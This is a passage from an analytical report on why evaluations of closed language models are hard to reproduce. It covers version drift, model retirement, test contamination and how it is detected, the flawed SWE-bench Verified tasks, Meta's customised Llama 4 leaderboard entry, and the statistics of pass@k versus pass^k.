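The third fault involved numerical precision. Anthropic's software calculated token probabilities in BF16, but a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for the chip) converted some of the steps to FP32. Different parts of the calculation could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token was dropped. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024, then removed it in late August 2025 when it fixed what it believed was the cause. Removing the workaround exposed a bug in the faster, approximate method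 that the software used to find the most probable tokens. With some batch sizes and model configurations, this method could pick entirely the wrong tokens, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It did not report what share of requests the second or third fault affected.

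Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users reported worse answers in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. An outsider with one score from each of two dates would have had much less evidence.

Anthropic also stated that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Even under this policy, quality could still vary with load by accident. *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance* reports daily and weekly cycles in an OpenAI model's performance, even though the snapshot, settings and prompts stayed the same. Traffic presumably follows the same cycles, so batch effects are one possible cause.

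### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Public concern about drift, meaning change in a service's behaviour over time, goes back to the summer of 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on several tasks, including judging whether a number is prime. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The general press covered this result in articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

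Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". They tested the same snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always called a number prime, while the June GPT-4 almost always called it composite. In their view, both versions were guessing and only the usual guess had changed.

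Narayanan and Kapoor used the case to distinguish capability from behaviour. A model gets its capabilities mainly from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, which developers don't repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning is cheaper, developers do it regularly, and it can bring out or suppress a capability. A model that stops showing an ability in response to a particular prompt may therefore still have it. They saw something similar in the programming task, where the study counted only answers that would run exactly as written. The June GPT-4 had started adding explanatory text around its code, which made the answer fail whether or not the code was correct.

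Chen and colleagues revised the study in October 2023 and added 500 composite numbers. Their breakdown of the answers gives these accuracies for GPT-4:

| Numbers tested | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The June results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation well, since a model that calls nearly every number composite will score about 50% on a balanced test. The March results fit it less well, because that version also got 70% of the composites right. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded numbers with a factor below 30, so that the last digit wouldn't help. The March GPT-4 could probably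 recognise easy composites but called the hard ones prime.

By June, GPT-4 had also stopped following the prompt's instruction to think step by step, and the average length of its answers had fallen from 638 characters in March to four. The instruction had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March, but it made almost no difference in June because the model ignored it. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this but doubted that the March reasoning was real, because the model would list the possible divisors and then, without doing any division, state that none of them worked. Chen and colleagues checked eight of the March answers by hand and found the logic mostly sound, with some arithmetic mistakes. Eight answers are too few to settle whether the March version was really testing for primes, so it's hard to say whether the June version had lost an ability or only changed how it answered.

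For someone who relied on that prompt, it mattered little in practice whether the model had lost a capability or only changed its behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can break a working product just as thoroughly. Some scores rose while others fell. GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the same 1,000 numbers, and GPT-4 rose from 1.2% to 37.8% on questions that require combining several facts.

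The study compared two dated snapshots that were both available at the time. It measured the change a user of the plain name "gpt-4" would experience when OpenAI moved that name from the March snapshot to the June one, and did not show that a fixed snapshot had changed.

### The jump of 20 November 2024

A longer series of tests, from materials science, is harder to interpret. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti, 2026) tested four GPT models at intervals over the 18 months to December 2025. Each time, the models had to predict a compound's bandgap, which largely determines how well it conducts electricity, from its chemical formula. At some point in the series, GPT-4's error differed from its own average by 9%, a fine-tuned GPT model's by 13%, GPT-3.5's by 19% and GPT-4o's by 43%.

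Venugopal and colleagues attribute the GPT-4o figure to a change at the endpoint on 20 November 2024, which they call undocumented. But their source for the change is OpenAI's page listing the release of a new snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Neowin's *OpenAI releases updated GPT-4o model that reclaims the No.1 spot* reported at the time that programmers could use the new version under that dated name or as "chatgpt-4o-latest".

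The name "gpt-4o" apparently still pointed to the August 2024 snapshot after the release of gpt-4o-2024-11-20. A user reported this in the forum thread *Feedback on gpt-4o-2024-11-20*, and a list in another thread, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, shows the same snapshot next to "gpt-4o". The list dates from June 2025 or later, because it includes a model from that month. If both posts are right, requests for "gpt-4o" would have reached the same snapshot on 19 and 21 November 2024.

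Venugopal and colleagues call the model "GPT-4o" and don't give the exact name they requested. They may have used "chatgpt-4o-latest", which did change, or switched to the new dated snapshot themselves. Or they may have used a fixed name and OpenAI changed something else that day. The first two explanations seem more likely because the date matches a public release, and neither involves a change to a fixed snapshot. The exact name would have shown which explanation is correct.

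The smaller movements could be better evidence of hidden changes, especially for the fine-tuned model, which has no public name that OpenAI could point to a different version. Venugopal and colleagues suggest either changes at OpenAI's end or randomness in the answers as the cause, but their results don't show which. They asked each question ten times at a temperature of 0.1, so some randomness remained.

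### What a fixed snapshot guarantees

OpenAI has described snapshots on its model pages as a way to lock in one version so that performance and behaviour stay consistent. In practice, this mostly covers the weights. The provider can still install faster software, fix an image encoder or move the model to other chips. Anthropic says it aims for the "same quality responses" on every platform, a weaker commitment than identical responses. Using a dated model name would not have protected users from Anthropic's three faults.

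OpenAI uses the word "snapshot" loosely. It calls "chat-latest" a snapshot but warns that it will regularly update the underlying model, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* also applied the word to "chatgpt-4o-latest". An evaluator therefore has to check what a provider says about the specific model name.

Even an unchanging snapshot is available only for a limited time. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although neither looks like a specialised variant. The minimum notice in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* is 60 days, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 61.

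| Snapshot | Retirement date | Time available | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 14 January 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |
| o3 (April 2025) | 11 December 2026 | 20 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
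| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 1 April 2027 | 17 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5.4 nano (March 2026) | 1 April 2027 | 12 months | 6 months |

*Retirement and notice dates from OpenAI and Anthropic. Time available runs from the snapshot's date.*

The apparent shortening is partly a selection effect. Models released in 2026 can appear in the table only if their developer has already decided to retire them, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 have no retirement date yet. Still, a team that tried to repeat a GPT-5 result a year and a half after the model's release would be too late.

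Models disappear from chat products sooner than from APIs. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after releasing it, but kept it in the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A study that used GPT-5.1 through the ChatGPT website could have become impossible to repeat while it was still in peer review.

### What retirement does to published findings

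Researchers also move on from models more quickly than they used to. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) followed 62 models through about 108,000 papers that cite them. She counted a paper as using a model only if the model helped produce the paper's results. Use of a typical model rose, peaked and then fell. She defined a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak. For each later year of release, the peak came 27% sooner and the lifespan was 23% shorter. At that rate, a model released three years after another has less than half the earlier model's lifespan ($0.77^3 \approx 0.46$).

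The figures for the newest models are uncertain. Trišović fitted a curve with three adjustable numbers to each model's yearly counts, and a model released in 2023 had only three yearly counts by the end of 2025. Such a curve passes through any three points exactly, so the fit is no evidence that the shape is right. A recent model also hasn't had time to show a late peak. She excluded models whose use was still rising, and the shortening remained strong when she required a longer record for each model. The direction of the trend is therefore more certain than its exact rate.

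These lifespans measure how long scientists keep using a model, not how long they can access it. After Trišović adjusted for release year, open-weight models did not clearly last longer. But researchers can still run an open-weight model that has fallen out of use, while a reader who doubts an old result from a closed model may no longer be able to run that model to check it.

After a model is retired, its published scores remain, but critics can no longer add a control or try a different prompt. In the argument about prime numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor could try composites on the March GPT-4 because OpenAI still offered it in July 2023. If OpenAI had already withdrawn it, they could have pointed out that the original test used only primes, but they couldn't have found out how the March version handled composites.

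Both 2026 studies will soon have this problem. Trišović used GPT-4.1 mini to decide whether each citing sentence described real use of a model, and OpenAI will shut GPT-4.1 mini down on 14 January 2027, nine months after her paper appeared. Another team could then test a replacement against hand-labelled sentences, as she did with the original, but couldn't repeat her classification.

The materials study depends even more on OpenAI's service, because a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini gave its best results on two of four tasks. OpenAI retires fine-tuned models along with their base model, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop letting its remaining self-service customers start new fine-tuning jobs.

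Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the downsides of retiring them. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. In both cases, access depends on the developer's agreement. By contrast, the best model on the bandgap task in the materials study was a fine-tuned Llama-3-70B, narrowly ahead of GPT-4.1 mini, and anyone with the hardware can still download the Llama weights and train them again.

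## What undisclosed training and design leave unknown

Even if every snapshot stayed available and gave repeatable answers, repeated runs could show how much a service's answers vary but not why it gets a question right. Suppose 100 of the 500 questions in the invented test were in the model's training data along with their answers. If the model gets all of those right and 65% of the other 400, it scores 360, which is the first team's 72%. A thousand more runs would bring the average closer to 72%, but they wouldn't show that the model gets only 65% of the questions that weren't in its training data.

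If test questions leaked into a model's training data, the leak would raise both the original team's score and the score of the team repeating the evaluation. Contamination alone therefore can't explain a gap between the scores unless the model changed between the two tests, but it does affect what both scores mean. So would a search tool that supplied some of the answers, or a difference between the tested version and the one customers get.

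### How test questions reach the training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where many tests are published. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) describe another way for test questions to enter training data, which they call indirect data leaking. Researchers send test questions to a chatbot to evaluate it, and the company then trains later versions on its users' conversations. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed training on conversations from the ChatGPT website but not on requests through the API.

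Balloccu and colleagues reviewed 212 papers from ChatGPT's first year that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The researchers in 90 of these papers used the ChatGPT website, and together they sent OpenAI about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, sometimes with the correct answers.

These figures measure exposure, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the material it used for training. They are also rough, because Balloccu and colleagues counted the whole dataset when a paper didn't mention taking a sample, which may overcount, and counted only the largest leak when several papers used the same dataset, which may undercount. Only about 6% of the samples came from sets that the papers identified as test or development data, and nearly all the rest came from datasets that the papers treated as a whole.

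A company would find it hard to remove leaked test questions because researchers surround them with instructions, shorten them or deliberately alter them, so a search for the original wording can miss them. Balloccu and colleagues argue that the instructions make a leaked question more useful for training than the same question on a web page, because they specify what the model should do with it.

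### Looking for contamination in the answers

Outsiders who can't see a model's training data have to infer from its behaviour whether it was trained on the test questions. Many methods check whether the model gives a test question a suspiciously high probability, so they don't work on services that don't return probabilities. The main alternative is a completion test, in which the evaluator shows the model the beginning of a question and checks whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model, completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems exactly after seeing the first 60% of each, but almost none of the problems published after its training.

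*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) examined how often this kind of test gives false alarms, using seven open-weight models. A model can sometimes guess the end of a question it has never seen. Given 80% of each problem from the 2026 AIME, which took place after all seven were trained, the models completed 6.2% of the problems exactly. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and little else is left to complete at that point. There were no false alarms when the models saw only 40% or 60%, so the result from Wu and colleagues is still good evidence of memorisation. Tests that accept a near match are less reliable. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a test based on word overlap flagged 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with eight words or fewer left, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25.

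A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Two of Anand's models were made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math models, the family that Wu and colleagues had found to be heavily contaminated, yet they showed almost no recall. They may have lost the exact wording of the problems but kept the benefit of having seen them, though Anand doesn't regard this as proven. Anand also cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a short period of reinforcement learning hid contamination from detectors, and closed reasoning models go through a lot of reinforcement learning. Some closed services also block output that closely matches their training data, as Balloccu and colleagues point out, and a completion test would then find nothing.

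A newer method doesn't need the model to recite anything. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, ask a model for the next token of a document twice, once with the preceding text alone and once with extracts from similar documents in the same dataset placed in front. Each position then gets a score:

$$\delta = [\text{correct with extracts}] - [\text{correct without}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the model's token matches the document and 0 if it doesn't, so δ is +1, 0 or −1. The extracts usually help when the document is unfamiliar but tend to interfere when the model has memorised it, which makes more of the scores negative. Only about one position in ten changes, so Lau and colleagues test just 16 positions per document, chosen from wording that the document shares with the extracts.

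On 11 open-weight models with known training data, the method had an AUC of 0.95 for whole datasets, meaning that it would rate a dataset used in training as more contaminated than an unused one about 95% of the time. Three older methods that also used only the model's output scored between 0.56 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. But the unused datasets were newer, and a difference in date can make the two groups easier to tell apart. Lau and colleagues also tried the method on commercial models and describe those results as mainly exploratory. The method is harder to apply to the newest closed models because it relies on the model's immediate prediction of the next token, and these models reason at length first.

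### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of how well models fix software. It has 500 tasks, each based on a bug report or change request from a public project, and a task counts as solved if the model's code passes hidden tests. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped using it on 23 February 2026, for reasons it gives in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

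One reason was faulty marking. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. For example, some hidden tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features it hadn't asked for. If no model could pass these 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest score a model could get honestly would be about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

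The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them referred to a later version of the software that had added a parameter the hidden tests required. OpenAI could read this reasoning, but outsiders usually can't.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their official fixes. Gemini recited one fix, including the line numbers, after being given little more than the task's ID. GPT-5 was given the official fixes and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases. The recitations are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. But OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model recalled, so nobody can subtract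 the effect from a published score.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since a contaminated test can make rivals look better, though OpenAI's evidence also included its own model. OpenAI told developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice in July after finding that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken (OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). The best models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the broken tasks rejected correct solutions and others accepted incomplete ones, so the errors don't all push scores in the same direction.

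Developers had already seen signs of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points to notes about it in the announcements of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which reported scores on the test anyway. He also objects to the private tests that developers now report alongside public ones. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, for instance, and disclosed nothing about what was in it. A private test is less likely to leak, but outsiders then have to trust the developer's marking as well. (An outside body can also keep a test sealed, which avoids that problem but raises others.)

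### Which part of the service produced the answer

An evaluator who sees only the final answer from a closed service can't tell whether the model, a search tool or a hidden prompt was responsible for it. If the service has a search tool, it could find a published copy of the test, and an answer it looked up would score the same as one the model worked out.

Parallel attempts can also raise a score without any change to the model. Suppose every question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, independently on each attempt. A service that makes one attempt scores 60%. If it makes seven and returns the majority answer, it scores

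$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{7-k} \approx 0.71$$

or about 71%. Real attempts are less independent than this, because a model often repeats the same mistake, so the gain would usually be smaller. But someone comparing this service with a single-attempt service that scored 69% could easily conclude that it contained the better model.

An evaluator can compare scores with and without the tools that the provider lets customers switch off, but can't do the same for hidden prompts or anything else the provider doesn't mention. The evaluator's own marking code can also change a model's score. In April 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A", and its overall score for Meta's Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43, though the model hadn't changed (The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*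 (2025)). Artificial Analysis could find and correct this problem itself because it was in its own code, whereas an evaluator can't inspect a provider's hidden prompts.

### The Llama 4 entry on LMArena

A developer can also submit one version of a model for testing and release another. LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, runs a public leaderboard called Chatbot Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores so that the chance of model A beating model B depends on the gap between them:

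$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(s_B-s_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 17 points means winning about 52%.

*The Llama 4 herd* (2025), published by Meta when it released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, reported an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which put that version in second place. The version people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd a week later. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version tended to write longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters.

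Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental", and LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

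Llama 4 is an open-weight model, so anyone could run the released file and easily confirm that it didn't match the leaderboard entry. With a closed model, outsiders could compare the entry only with the service, which the developer could change at any time.

### Choosing the best of many variants

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 private variants from Meta on LMArena's main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. A developer could test many variants and publish only the one it preferred. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and also has models on the leaderboard.

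Picking the highest score favours lucky variants as well as good ones. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our response* correctly objects that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was only noise. This is consistent with the paper's point that a developer can pick the entry that scored higher by chance.

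The two sides disagree mainly about the size of the advantage. The paper is unclear about its simulated gain, which is about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points with 50 variants and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply, argues that the simulation's result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers chose to put into it.

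A rough calculation supports LMArena on this point. The margins of error in the paper's experiment were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average. Four times as many votes would halve this excess, and votes cast after choosing the best entry would gradually remove it.

The objection is not only about luck, because variants can really differ. LMArena argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That argument works if the developer releases the variant it picked and readers care mainly about which answers people vote for. After Llama 4, neither can be assumed. Willison complained that LMArena's first reply did not address selection, and that the public could have learned something from the unpublished scores about how well each company was doing. LMArena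 has since said that if a developer tests more than ten variants at once, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model gets 2,000 new votes.

Singh and colleagues also argue that the leaderboard gives large companies more data to train on. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. LMArena replied that open models had received 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Most of that disagreement is about definitions, because the paper counts fully open-source models, which received 8.9%, separately from open-weight models. Together, the two groups received 38.6%.

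In a separate experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The experiment still shows that a model can improve greatly on one kind of test without improving much in general.

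### What a closed model can be used to study

Michaelov and colleagues identify three problems with closed models. The versioning problem is that a result may not apply to the next model offered under the same name. The credit assignment problem is that researchers can't separate the language model from the rest of the service. The information restriction problem is that researchers get only text, but many questions require probabilities or access to the model's internal calculations.

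One way to test a model's grammar is to compare the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and to a nearly identical incorrect one. If the model returns only text, a researcher has to ask it which sentence is correct, which is a different task and favours larger models with more fine-tuning.

How much each problem matters depends on what the researcher wants to find out:

| Research goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
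|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate one model | Only if versioning is solved | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explain the internal mechanism | No | Sometimes; may need training data or code |

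*Adapted from Michaelov and colleagues.*

They know of no provider that meets the conditions in the middle rows. By this standard, the 72% in the invented example shows that the service reached that score once, but it isn't a reliable basis for predicting next year's score or ranking the model against another. By the same standard, a mathematical proof written by a closed model is as good as any other proof that passes the checks.

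The table is stricter about comparisons than the paper's argument. Elsewhere, Michaelov and colleagues accept that if the versioning problem were solved, researchers could evaluate and compare closed models as complete commercial products, though they couldn't explain why one did better than another.

### Testing a product as a product

This exception covers a lot of practical testing. A hospital choosing between two services to summarise patient letters will buy the whole service, including its prompts, filters and tools. It doesn't need to know which part makes the summaries good, and it would learn less from testing the model alone.

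A hospital choosing a service to handle its letters needs a test that resembles its own work. If a service did well on a public test because its search tool found the answers online, or because its model had memorised them, that advantage will disappear on private letters. The hospital can deal with both problems by testing the services on its own recent letters, without learning how they work. However, the provider may change the service after the purchase, and then the hospital has to test again.

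Evaluators can test a product without knowing its parts, as long as no one applies the result to tasks unlike the ones tested. Many published claims are broader than that. A statement that a model "reasons better" than its predecessor is about the model itself and about tasks in general, so a score for the whole service on one public test supports it only weakly.

### Open weights without open data

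Open weights largely solve the versioning and credit assignment problems, but they don't show whether a model was trained on the test data. Researchers could download Qwen2.5 but still had to check for contamination indirectly, with completion tests. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that unknown overlap between training and test data can seriously distort results, so the unqualified "yes" their table gives for evaluating open-weight models seems too generous.

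When training data is open, researchers can search it for test problems. Anand searched the full training data of OLMo 2 for passages from MATH-500. Of the 346 problems that were long enough, 183 had a 15-word passage that appeared in the data. Of the 219 long enough for a 25-word passage, 77 had a match, and a match of that length is very unlikely to occur by chance.

Finding a test question in the training data doesn't show how much it raised the score. Anand ran completion tests on the next model, Olmo 3, and the problems it completed weren't mainly the ones found in the older data. The comparison is imperfect because Olmo 3's developers had removed test questions from the later stages of its training. A word search also misses paraphrases and translations. Measuring the effect properly would require retraining the model without the test questions. Open data and code make this possible,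 but it is very expensive for a large model.

### The dispute over closed models as baselines

A baseline is an existing system that researchers compare a new method with. Rogers and colleagues argued in 2023 that closed models make bad baselines, and ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for major language-processing conferences, tells reviewers not to ask for them. If a new method scores lower than a closed model, nobody can tell whether the method is worse or the closed model was trained on the test data. Comparisons with closed models are often careless too. Some papers that Balloccu and colleagues reviewed tested open models on a whole benchmark but the closed model on only a sample.

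Defenders of closed models say these are the most capable systems available, so a field that ignored them would measure progress against weaker ones. Michaelov and colleagues reply that the evidence for this superiority comes from the same kind of unreliable comparison, so a reported score isn't a good reason to choose a closed model for research. Their objection is fair when a closed model's lead is a few points, but less persuasive when the lead is large and appears on many tests, including new ones, because contamination and hidden tools would have to explain all of it.

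Another defence of using closed models is that hundreds of millions of people talk to them, so a study of how they affect users' beliefs, or of the harm they cause, has to test the systems in use. Michaelov and colleagues agree, asking only that researchers justify the choice. They are less sympathetic to the argument that closed models are cheaper and easier to use, since several companies now run open-weight models for a low price and public research services give free access to those models' internal states.

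If a new open method beats a closed model that may have seen the test, the result is more impressive because contamination would have helped the closed model. If the method loses, the result shows very little, since contamination could explain the loss. A closed model can therefore serve as a high mark to aim for, a use Michaelov and colleagues accept, but a reviewer shouldn't reject a method for falling short of it.

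## What one success or one failure shows about capability

When someone says a model "can" solve research-level mathematics problems, they may mean that it has solved one, that it solves a stated share of them, or that it solves them every time. Each of these claims needs different evidence, as does the claim that it can't solve them, and it's easy to collect evidence for one claim but state another as the conclusion.

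| Claim | Evidence needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has done this once | An output that others can check, and a record that the model produced it | An error in the output, or a sign that it came from somewhere else |
| It does this at a stated rate | A count of every attempt, on tasks chosen in advance, with the set-up described | A clearly different rate in a new sample with the same set-up |
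| It does this every time | Many attempts at each task and at close variants, with no failures | One genuine failure |
| It cannot do this | Many failures with varied prompts, tools and effort settings | One genuine success |

### A single success

A formal proof is the clearest case of a success that nobody needs to reproduce. A proof checker, a program such as Lean, verifies every step, and anyone can rerun the check even when the model is no longer available. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two examples: formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. Contamination is much less of a worry with an open problem, because there was no published solution for the model to memorise.

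A proof checker verifies only the proof, so readers have to trust whoever ran the model about how many attempts failed first and how much a person helped.

A published transcript of a success is weaker evidence of capability than a randomly sampled one, because someone chose it. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time. A person who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one success, and its transcript will look the same as one from a model that succeeds 95% of the time. A correct answer refutes the claim that the model can't do the task, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Likewise, a selected screenshot of a chatbot miscounting some blocks proves that it sometimes miscounts them, but not that it usually does.

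An evaluator has to report failures as well as successes to state a success rate. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of the ten research-level problems in the second batch of First Proof, a mathematics test. Ten problems give only a rough estimate of the rate, but readers know how many the model tried.

### Success at least once and success every time

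Evaluators who run each task several times can report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. The two numbers can be quite different. Pass@k is useful when programmers can test the model's code automatically and keep whichever version works. But a customer whose refund goes wrong gets no benefit from other attempts that would have succeeded. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced pass^k for this kind of work.

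If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and *k* is at most *n*. The second formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes. The first finds the share that contain only failures and subtracts it from 1.

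The same attempts can support very different headline scores, depending on whether a report uses pass@*k* or pass^*k*. Suppose a model succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts and *k* is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts from the ten. One choice contains only failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. In 35 choices, all three attempts succeed, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%.

Putting the observed success rate of 0.7 straight into the formulas for independent attempts gives biased estimates of 97% ($1 - 0.3^3$) for pass@3 and 34% ($0.7^3$) for pass^3. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this method consistently underestimates pass@k, and by the same reasoning it overestimates pass^k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that this happens because the method in effect draws from the recorded attempts with replacement,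 so it can count one lucky success three times.

The same paper advises calculating either measure separately for each task and then averaging, because the average success rate doesn't determine either measure. The 72% in the invented example could come from a model that always gets the same 360 questions right and the other 140 wrong, in which case its pass@4 and pass^4 would both be 72%. It could also come from a model that has a 72% chance on every question, in which case its pass@4 would be 99% and its pass^4 only 27%. The first team ran its test once, so it can't tell whether it has one of these models or something in between.

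Real models differ in this way too. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of financial auditing, reports eight runs per model:

| Model | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 50% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 18% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 19% | 18% |

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same average score, but Gemini passed 18% of the tasks in all eight runs, while Kimi passed essentially no task in all eight. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 87% of the tasks at least once and 44% every time, so on 43% of the tasks a single run could have produced either a pass or a failure.

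The gap can be even wider with more attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks and let them try each one 20 times. Kimi K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.9%, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single attempts, at 58.3%, but second on pass^20, at 46.9%. The pass^20 figures are probably a little too high because they use the shortcut. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts gets $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, instead of the zero the unbiased formula would give.

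The formulas also assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. An agent that cancels a booking on its first attempt will find no booking to cancel on its second, unless the evaluator resets the system in between. The provider of a closed model may also change something partway through the attempts. An evaluator can reduce this risk by making all the attempts close together, but the results then apply only to the service as it was that day.

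### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* on 24 November 2026 to test whether models get easy questions right every time. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 prompts, in 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as an original question, or seed, and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic.

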